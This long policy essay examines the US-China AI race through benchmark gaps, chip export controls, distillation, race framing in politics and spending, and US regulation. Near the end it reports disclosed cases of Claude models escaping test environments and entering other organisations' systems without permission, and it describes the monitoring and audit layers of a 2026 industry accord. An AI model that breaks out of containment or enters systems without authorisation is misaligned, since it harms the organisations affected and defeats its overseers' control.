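This is a backward-looking gap. A government deciding whether it can safely pause needs the forward-looking gap, which is how long its rival will take to match today's best model. The two can be very different. Kimi K3's backward-looking gap was about five months on Epoch's index, but scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, until March 2027, eleven months later. The forecast assumes that recent trends continue in a straight line.

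A gap that is short in months can also be large in ability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been an average of four months and 8 index points behind closed ones, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that the frontier usually advances 14 points a year, so 8 points would normally take about seven months. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the closed models had just made an unusually large jump.

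### Why the scores mislead

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro only two months behind. CAISI estimated eight months, partly because it included tests that the developers could not have seen. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The two were nearly level on public science and mathematics questions. Developers choose which results to publish, and public questions tend to end up in training data. CAISI works for a rival government, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and the British estimate is close to its own.

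Scores close to 100 per cent also make gaps look small. On one mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 96 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 99. The gap was only 3 percentage points, but the Chinese model made four times as many mistakes. This is a reason to be wary of the percentages in headlines. The Stanford index gave a gap of 2.7 per cent in April 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6 per cent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state press, gave around 3 per cent in October. The apparent doubling of the gap by June and its halving by October may only reflect different people using different tests.

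The measured lead also depends on which abilities are tested. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested vision or work as an agent and none tested hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking, which is one of the abilities governments worry about most.

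These comparisons cover only publicly known models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 thinks that American companies' longer safety testing may hide another month of their lead.

Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said in July that China had caught up. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might end up nine months behind. Much of the difference between these assessments probably comes from when models are released, because the gap looks smallest just after the follower releases a model and largest just after the leader does. A US lead of four to nine months is a fair guess for the end of 2026.

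Premise 2 is right that China is close. Whether the United States would lose its lead by slowing down depends on how China keeps up. Suppose the lead is seven months and American companies stop work for six. If Chinese companies make their own progress, the lead shrinks to one month. If they mostly copy American models, they soon run out of things to copy, and the lead hardly shrinks. Chinese companies do both. Copying probably helps them a good deal, but Kimi K3 beat every American model at designing web pages, and a company cannot overtake its rivals by copying alone.

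### Eric Schmidt's forecast

Most warnings about China's progress in AI have no dates, so nobody can check them. In a speech in November 2017, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, that "by 2025 they will be better than us", and that by 2030 China would dominate the AI industries. AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* records the remarks.

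For frontier models, the first two predictions were wrong. China had no equivalent of ChatGPT in 2022. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch's index, while the best Chinese models scored about 145, a level American models had reached that spring. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American.

Schmidt was right that China would narrow the gap, which had once been as much as five years, according to DW. The forecast for 2030 is about industries rather than models, and China already leads in drones and factory robots. The warning may also have helped to prevent what it predicted. In 2018 the United States set up a national commission on AI, chaired by Schmidt, and its final report called for substantially more investment. But private companies built the models that kept the country ahead, and they had plenty of commercial reasons to do so.

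### Export controls

Export controls are the main American tool for keeping the lead. They target compute, which is easier to keep from a rival than ideas are. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, to send a controlled chip to China. The bureau introduced the first broad controls in October 2022, covering advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and revised them a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security (2023)). The controls also reach some goods made abroad with American technology, so they can stop a factory in Taiwan from selling a chip to a customer in Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) enlarged this category of goods.

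For most of 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration loosened export controls. In early 2025 it said it would not enforce President Biden's worldwide licensing rule for AI chips. That spring it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, but it reversed that decision in the summer. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, which could otherwise buy on those companies' behalf.

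The biggest change came in January 2026. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse licences to sell advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with a case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and anything weaker. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each chip model to China to half the number shipped to American users.

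The administration tightened the controls again on 16 November 2026, the day before Trump was due in Shenzhen for a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Chinese companies had been getting round the controls legally by renting chips abroad. A company in Beijing would send its training data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there on Nvidia chips and download the result. Under the new rule, data centres anywhere in the world need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) adds that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences to buy advanced chips, because the chips might end up in China. The rule exempts systems that online retailers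 and social media companies use. This exemption could be broad, since some of China's largest AI developers are also online retailers or social media companies. The Chinese government condemned the rule and threatened countermeasures.

Extensive networks also smuggle restricted Nvidia chips into China, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that American officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024. Reuters says that the Commerce Department knowingly ignored smuggling, and that its delay in replacing the Biden rule let billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reach data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Nobody knows how much of China's compute comes from smuggled chips.

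Critics say the chip controls have failed. The newsletter Memorandum (2026) points out that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot all narrowed the gap while the controls were in force, and that DeepSeek V4 runs on Huawei's chips. The controls have also encouraged Chinese companies to make cheap open models that need less compute, and have made self-reliance more urgent for the Chinese government.

The defence of the chip controls is that the gap might have closed completely without them. Chinese companies would have little reason to smuggle chips and rent them in Malaysia if Huawei's were as good. Running a finished model on Huawei chips is also much easier than training one on them. So many chips got through before November 2026 that the period is a poor test of what strict controls would do.

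Both sides may be right, because the controls can slow China now and still leave it with a stronger chip industry in ten years. The controls make more sense for someone who expects the next few years to settle the competition than for someone who expects it to last decades.

### The case for a decisive advantage

A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI began to speed up its own development. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely unless countries agree to slow down. At ten times the ordinary pace, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of ordinary progress. The follower might still be only seven months behind, but by then the leader could have weapons that the follower could not counter.

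Hacking is probably the quickest way to use such a lead, because it needs no factories. A state whose AI was much better at finding flaws in software could break into its rival's data centres, steal or sabotage the models being trained there, and cut its commanders off from their forces. The rival's best protection would be to find and fix the flaws first, and it would need a good model of its own to do that.

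The most serious fear is that advanced AI could suddenly leave a rival without a nuclear deterrent. Some analysts worry that it could find the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that stops every missile. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Decoys, for example, are cheap, and a bomb can be delivered by ship. But even a mistaken fear of losing its deterrent could make a government quicker to fire in a crisis.

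A lead of months would be decisive only if AI research sped up sharply without running short of chips or electricity. The leader would also have to keep its methods secret, turn them into usable power before the rival caught up, and be willing to use that power. The rival would have to refrain from striking first when it saw the threat. During its four-year atomic monopoly, the United States neither disarmed the Soviet Union nor deterred it from blockading Berlin.

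### How leads leak away

A rival can copy some advances instead of inventing them. One way is distillation, in which a company puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Axios reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The method has limits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may help to explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. One plausible reason is that American models often refuse to answer questions about hacking, so a model trained on their answers learns little about it.

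Espionage could give a rival the whole model. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who steals them can run the model without understanding how it was made. Even with its spies' help, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and factories for its atomic bomb, whereas a stolen model needs only computers to run.

Armed forces are also slow to adopt new technology, because they have to buy a system, test it, connect it to their other equipment and train people to use it. If one army takes five years and another takes four, the faster army will be ahead even if it started with a model seven months older. Businesses have the same problem to a lesser degree, and many do not need the best model. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, thinks the American strategy of betting on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper open models.

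This case holds only if progress stays gradual, AI companies cannot keep their secrets, and armies keep adopting AI slowly. The last condition does not hold for hacking, and an army at war can move much faster, as Russia's did with drones. The copier also needs enough compute. A country that can run a million copies of a model as programmers or hackers is far stronger than one that can run fifty thousand. A lead in compute is therefore likely to last longer than a lead in models, which is a better argument for export controls than any gap in months between models.

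For now, the evidence favours the view that leads in AI models do not last, since Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within a year. This weakens premise 3. In the nineteenth century China fell behind Europe over many decades, whereas a country seven months behind in AI can do most of what the leader can.

Premise 3 would be stronger if copying stopped working, which could happen if American companies kept their best models to themselves and blocked distillation. But a rival that depended on copying would then fall further behind, and the United States could slow down with less risk of losing its lead. The argument from rivalry is strongest if China can keep pace by its own efforts until AI begins to improve itself rapidly, and a lead of a few months then decides the outcome. Nobody can rule this out, but it is a much narrower claim than the claim that whoever is ahead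 in AI wins.

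## Race framing and public investment

Race framing describes AI development as a contest between nations that one side will win. People who ask governments for money use the version in which whoever is ahead in AI wins, though that claim may be too broad. Race framing bears most directly on premise 4, that public money and light regulation keep a country in the lead.

Framing an issue means identifying a problem, who is to blame and a remedy. Suppose a company wants to build a data centre outside a small town. If the problem is that China may overtake the United States in AI, the remedy is to approve the building quickly. If the problem is rising electricity bills, the company is to blame and the remedy is to make it pay for its own power. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a councillor who has accepted the first will feel awkward about delaying the project to ask about water pipes,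 because the delay would seem to set the United States back in the race.

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, calls the strongest form of race framing "securitisation". A speaker presents something as a threat to a country's survival, and if the audience agrees, measures that were hard to justify start to look necessary.

### Who uses race framing in Washington

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China released its AI plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later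 concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Officials soon used the same language. Axios' *AI is getting caught up in politics* reports that the first Trump administration said it aimed to dominate a technology race with China and set aside money for AI through its research agencies. In 2021 the national commission that Eric Schmidt chaired, many of whose members came from the industry, recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI and build closer ties with AI companies. President Biden told Congress that April that China and other countries were "closing in fast", and asked for more research money. The second Trump administration continued to describe AI as a race while reversing much of Biden's policy.

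Companies and investors have used race framing to ask for quite different things.

| Who | The argument | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to armed forces | The Pentagon must spend more on AI to counter China | Contracts, including one worth $249 million for Scale AI and others worth up to $10 billion for Palantir |
| OpenAI | American AI must prevail over Chinese AI | Faster building of data centres, government customers and looser copyright rules |
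| Anthropic | China could overtake America militarily if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter export controls, which also hold back Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Permission to sell more chips abroad |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher | The free world needs a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electricity | Returns for a hedge fund of over $1.5 billion that invests in energy, chips and data centres |

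Anthropic and Nvidia both treat AI as a race between nations but reach opposite conclusions about whether to sell chips to China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, sided with Nvidia, arguing that winning means getting the world to run on American technology. Race framing is therefore a poor guide to choosing a policy, though it makes almost any policy sound urgent. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a similar line from Google's submission, that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of the global competition over AI.

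Many of these people plainly believed what they said, even if they also had a motive for saying it. Werner, who thinks race framing is dangerous, finds in the early writings of Altman and of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all game. The officials who designed Biden's export controls were not in the business of selling chips. Several had worked at CSET, which received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. That foundation, since renamed, is now Transformer's main funder, so it has supported both people who shaped the race policy and a publication that criticises the race story.

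Other uses of the race framing seem more practical. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Wall Street analysts on a call that "we are at war with China". A Democratic congressional aide told Vox (2021) that the best way to enact a progressive agenda was to use China as a threat.

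### Counting the language

Researchers at CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles, published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019, for descriptions of AI as a competition. Most writers who described AI this way were explaining events, rather than calling for change or criticising the frame. The Americans who most often used the frame to call for change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Outside the US, the most frequent such calls came from the French and Russian governments, so the frame appeals to countries that are behind as well as those that are ahead.

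*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a later and much larger search by the same centre, covered 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. For the competition frame, it looked for mentions of AI within 20 characters of a term such as "Sputnik", "rivalry" or "arms race". It compared this frame with three others: that AI will take people's jobs, that it will make everyone rich, and that it will produce killer robots.

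| Frame | Occurrences, 2012 to 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, but over 95 per cent of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI used none of them. Many were plain financial reporting.

The competition frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan and Putin's remark to the students. The early peak is less surprising given that the count included rivalry between companies as well as between countries, and Google was the organisation these articles mentioned most. The largest source was PR Newswire, a press release distributor, with 380 occurrences. It and two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied about 30 per cent of the total, so much of this coverage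 was companies writing about themselves. The data end two years before ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have repeated the count on the same scale since.

AI Now Institute compiled a timeline of American statements about an AI arms race from November 2017 to September 2023. A researcher picked the relevant articles by hand from daily Google alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race" and "China antitrust US". The timeline is a good record of who said what, but it cannot show that race framing became more common, because the alerts would not have picked up people who discussed AI without mentioning China. It also wrongly credits President Biden with a warning that his own administration's emphasis "could send the wrong message", and wrongly describes the CHIPS Act, which mainly subsidises American chip factories, as a law that blocks exports to China.

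Some speakers describe the contest between governments as one between civilisations. In 2019 Craig Smith, who hosted the national commission's podcast, attributed part of China's advantage to its Confucian culture. In 2023 an American general said that the US military's approach to AI was more ethical than its adversaries' because America is a "Judeo-Christian society". Such talk makes negotiation look pointless, since governments cannot easily change their civilisation as part of a deal. It can also put people of Chinese descent under suspicion. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative to find Chinese spies in American research institutions, and critics accused it of racial profiling.

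### Race framing in Beijing and Moscow

In the Chinese government's version of the frame, the problem is instead dependence on foreign technology, the culprit is an American government that wants to hold China back, and the remedy is self-reliance. This version doesn't depend on any country winning a race. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which were all enormously important even though no country won them.

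Russian officials instead complain of a Western monopoly and propose "sovereign" models as the remedy. Sergey Boyarsky's claim that three countries are in the race flattered Russia, but it also helped justify the law that favours sovereign models.

Each government's statements about the race become evidence for the other. The White House's 2025 plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Rendall and colleagues think that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. Werner goes further, arguing that a Chinese leader who believed second place meant permanent subjugation would have reason to catch up by any means, including theft, or to stop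 everyone by disrupting the production of advanced chips in Taiwan.

Some experimental evidence suggests that talk of rivalry changes attitudes in China. In *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, researchers reminded a random selection of Chinese internet users about either competition with America in AI or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. These reminders made people more willing to share their data with private companies. Chinese AI developers could therefore benefit from race framing too.

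### Where the public money goes

The largest American programme, the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion to help companies build factories in the United States. Part of it began as the Endless Frontier Act, a research bill that Senator Chuck Schumer promoted as an answer to Chinese competition. But when the White House announced the final law, it listed countering China last among the expected benefits, after lowering costs, creating jobs and strengthening supply chains. The factories also make chips for cars and phones, so only part of this money counts as support for AI.

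In defence, the justification is more often China alone. The Pentagon's request for AI more than doubled, from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, according to Transformer, but the national commission wanted a fivefold rise. Scharre's estimate of $5 billion for 2020 used a broader definition. In 2023 the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a plan to put thousands of cheap autonomous drones into service within two years, and said it would help overcome China's advantage in numbers. Replicator cost about $1 billion over two years. For 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems of all kinds, most of it for uncrewed aircraft.

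Federal support for data centres is harder to add up, because it consists mainly of public land, faster permits and tax breaks. One clear sum is the Department of Energy's $1 billion loan in November 2025 to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. The energy secretary said the loan would help win the AI race. State governments probably give up more. Over thirty states exempt data centres from sales tax, mostly to compete with one another, and Virginia's exemption cost it nearly $1 billion in fiscal year 2023.

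The European Union also justifies its AI spending by citing a race, but it counts the United States among the countries ahead. In February 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, told a summit in Paris that the AI race was far from over. She announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion, including a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of the total. The Commission planned to take its own first contributions from existing programmes, so some of the money would have gone to technology anyway.

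All these sums are small compared with what companies spend. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are expected to spend $635 billion in 2026, or about $1.7 billion a day.

| Programme | Public money | Time the four companies take to invest as much |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act, semiconductor funding over several years | $52.7 billion | 30 days |
| EU fund for large AI data centres | €20 billion (about $21 billion) | 12 days |
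| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, 2026 | $13.4 billion | 8 days |
| Pentagon request for AI, 2024 | $1.8 billion | 1 day |
| Three Mile Island loan | $1 billion | 14 hours |

Halving the company figure to exclude warehouses and similar spending would make little difference. The companies invest mostly for commercial reasons. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes the scale of American investment to the belief that frontier AI will soon make the economy far more productive. The companies also fear competition from each other, and Microsoft would have to worry about Google even without Chinese competition.

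Public money can still matter where companies will not spend. They have little reason to pay for basic research that their competitors can copy, or for weapons that only an army would buy, and chip factories cost more to build and run in Arizona than in Taiwan. But this is a much narrower case than premise 4, and subsidising research does not always preserve a lead. Issues in Science and Technology's *Sputnik 2.0* gives the example of solar panels, where American firms did the earliest research and the federal government greatly expanded its funding in the 1970s. By 2019 American factories made only 9.8 per cent of the solar panels available in the United States.

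### What voters think of the race

Most Americans would like their country to lead in AI, but surveys differ on how strongly they feel about it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) used a verbal scale, and only 43 per cent of 3,488 adults chose "extremely" or "very" important. Among people under 30, the share was 26 per cent. Neither survey asked what respondents would give up for the lead, and it is easy to support national leadership when no trade-off is mentioned.

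The Pew survey also found that 36 per cent of Americans think China is ahead in developing AI, while 12 per cent think the United States is. The more common belief is roughly the reverse of the truth, at least for frontier models. Years of warnings about falling behind may have contributed to it.

RAND found a hint that people care more about AI itself than about China as a rival. Respondents who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership in it, but were no more worried than others about Chinese leadership.

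Surveys like these cannot show whether mentioning China changes anyone's mind, because they do not show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare the answers. The closest thing to such a test for public spending is an April 2021 poll of 1,138 likely voters by Vox and the polling group Data for Progress. Half the respondents read that more public investment in science and technology would help America keep its competitive edge over China, and the other half read the same about Europe. Support was 66 per cent in the China group and 67 per cent in the Europe group.

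So naming China did no more to raise support for spending than naming a group of allies. But every group read about a rival, so the poll can't show whether competition in general makes people keener to spend. With about 570 people in each group, chance could also have hidden a real difference of around 5 percentage points. The question was about science and technology as a whole, not AI.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report, describes an earlier experiment on military AI. Researchers told all 2,000 respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between America and China was beginning. One group then read an article arguing that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another read a warning that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. A third read a similar warning with an appeal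 from Stephen Hawking to humanity's common interests, and a control group read nothing more.

The article about staying ahead of China made little difference to whether people wanted more investment in military AI. Musk's warning reduced agreement by 27 per cent, according to GovAI, while Hawking's had little effect. The experiment was flawed because the control group had also just read about an arms race. It therefore tested whether repeating the race framing adds to its effect, and the framing might still have affected people who had not heard it before. The messages did not change how many people declined to answer, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*, which rules out one other possible problem.

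In a more recent test, the Rainey Center, an American policy group, gave 1,017 registered voters pairs of arguments for building data centres and asked which was more persuasive. Rainey Center's *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026) reports that the argument about jobs won 65 per cent of its pairings, while the warning that China would otherwise win the "AI arms race" won 40 per cent, and only 43 per cent among Republicans. In another test, however, the Rainey Center found that the China argument "still carries real weight". The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) describes a June poll in which only 29 per cent of respondents thought that data centres were important for national security in the race with China.

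Other research suggests that race framing is more likely to increase support for public investment. Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, used survey experiments and natural experiments in Britain, Taiwan and Israel, and concluded that people become more willing to bear economic costs when an adversary competes with their country in technology. In a pilot study of 199 Americans, Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, found less support for encouraging the use of a technology when a foreign country owned it. However, people who refuse to use a rival's product may not be willing to pay taxes to develop a domestic one.

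Some framing can change what people think about AI subsidies. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of 2,142 Americans a positive message about AI's effects on the environment, which raised support for subsidising AI adoption. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for China, which would describe the same AI spending programme to everyone but mention China to only half of them. The test would be cheap, and it is strange that people who have argued about race framing for nearly ten years have not done it.

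### Would governments have spent the money anyway?

Race framing could still influence politicians even if it doesn't move voters. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer.

The CHIPS Act is the best example for the view that race framing increases public investment. Seventeen Republican senators voted for a large industrial subsidy, which their party usually opposes, and competition with China was probably the main reason for many of them. But a worldwide chip shortage had also halted car factories, and nearly all of the most advanced chips came from Taiwan. The European Union, Japan and South Korea also subsidised chip factories in the same period. It therefore seems likely that the United States would have had some programme without race framing, though it might have been smaller or come later.

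Lin and Zhu (2025) offer broader evidence from federal subsidies between 2010 and 2021, using more than two million observations, each covering one company in one year. Companies that faced more competition from Chinese imports were significantly more likely to receive support, as were companies in industries targeted by China's "Made in China 2025" plan. This suggests that rivalry influences where public money goes. But those industries include aircraft, medicines and electronics, which governments tend to subsidise anyway, and a company losing sales to Chinese imports has more reason than most to ask for help. Lin and Zhu also studied what companies faced rather than what politicians said, and a government can respond to Chinese competition without calling it a race.

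The strongest evidence against the power of race framing is that Congress did not provide the AI research funding that a bipartisan group of senators, including Schumer, called for in 2024. The group had adopted the national commission's goal of at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research and development. The second Trump administration talks more about winning than any before it, yet Kellogg Insight's *Can America Win the New Race for Scientific Leadership* contrasts its efforts to cut federal spending with the Cold War policy of paying for more science. In July 2026, Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation was still telling senators that competition with China called for a new approach to research (Atkinson 2026).

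Data centres are a harder case for the federal government because local people can block them. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia, estimates that public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects. The institute calls AI "the arms race of the 21st century", but most opponents are presumably thinking about the data centre near them. Linking data centres to a national AI campaign can even reduce support for them. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reports that new ones get less support when a survey question mentions President Trump.

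Race framing has probably made the most difference to military programmes such as Replicator, which would have been hard to justify in that form without China. It may have added votes and money for chip factories. It has had much less effect on private investment, which is the main source of the American lead, so the part of premise 4 about spending is weak for frontier models and stronger for military AI.

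## Race framing and AI regulation

Premise 4 also holds that light regulation keeps a country in the lead. American companies were citing rivalry with China to argue against regulation well before ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The law professor Gilad Abiri, who cites the notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for this kind of argument, which holds that a country should win first and deal with the dangers afterwards.

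The argument that AI is a race between nations could have changed American law even if it is wrong. A government can cite the race to justify repealing a rule when the repeal would not speed up its AI development.

### Biden's order and the action plan

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information to the government. Three days later he signed his own order, meant to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House called Biden's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership.

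David Sacks made the race argument on 27 January, just after DeepSeek's new reasoning model alarmed American investors. He wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added, "Obviously not." But China had already had binding rules on generative AI for almost a year and a half.

Rivalry was the stated reason for revoking Biden's executive order on AI, but Trump would very likely have revoked it anyway. He had promised to do so during the campaign, and he revoked dozens of Biden's other orders on the same day. DeepSeek released its R1 model that day, too late to have influenced him.

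The companies made their case in March, when the administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. According to Abiri, OpenAI warned that state laws could "undermine" national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked for fewer barriers to rapid AI deployment and warned that an electricity shortage might drive American developers abroad.

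The US federal government's plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), came out in July. It called for less "red tape" and compared the contest with China to the space race. Arbel and Tokson note that it also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. It is hard to see how removing a reference to climate change would help America beat China. The administration plainly had other reasons for disliking the old rules, and the January order had set the direction of policy before any company sent in its advice.

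### The attempts to override state laws

With few federal rules left to remove, the companies were mainly concerned about state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and its supporters relied heavily on arguments about competition with China. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a trade group, who called the moratorium "important in the race against China". A lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand.

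The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, although senators of both parties talk about beating China. This is the clearest case in which rivalry was the stated reason for deregulation but did not decide the outcome. The earlier House vote is weak evidence that the argument persuades legislators, because the moratorium was a short passage in a very large tax and spending bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the passage was there.

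In December 2025 Trump tried another approach and ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the administration still needed Congress. The White House (2026) proposed a National Policy Framework for AI, which was still only a proposal in July. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) also mentions the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

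Meanwhile the companies had begun to change their position. In spring 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, an Illinois bill that would require AI developers to produce safety reports, as laws in California and New York already did. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, calls this approach "reverse federalism" in Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. If enough large states pass similar laws, companies will in practice have a single national standard without Congress acting. In June OpenAI proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law.

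Chinese models were still only about eight months behind when OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, so winning the race was not what changed the company's mind. It seems more likely that OpenAI had objected mainly to having to follow many different state laws, and that it was willing to accept safety reports. Axios suggests that the companies also knew how hard it would be to get a law through Congress. The complaint about conflicting laws is reasonable but has little to do with China. A company selling AI in all fifty states would prefer one set of rules even without foreign competitors.

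### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In early June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a government review of frontier models before their release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes this as a return to the policy he ended 17 months earlier, when he revoked Biden's order. Unlike the old requirements, the new review is voluntary.

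The administration took the same approach in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Despite its name, the accord covers today's frontier models. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and he ordered federal agencies to use his term the same day.

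Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that before the accord, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits.

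1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. It looks for dangers involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems they found.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the controls again.
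4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

If a model under test finds a way onto the internet, the monitoring software should raise an alarm. If an engineer had switched the software off to save time, the internal team should notice, and if the team missed it or kept quiet, the auditor should find out. The board's committee would then read the auditor's report and tell the company to fix the problem. The accord gives no one authority over the board, whereas a bank, which has similar checks, also answers to a regulator that can fine it or shut it down.

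The text of Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He also spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A company that broke its promise might still be liable for misleading its customers or investors, though it is unclear whether the law on that would cover such a general pledge.

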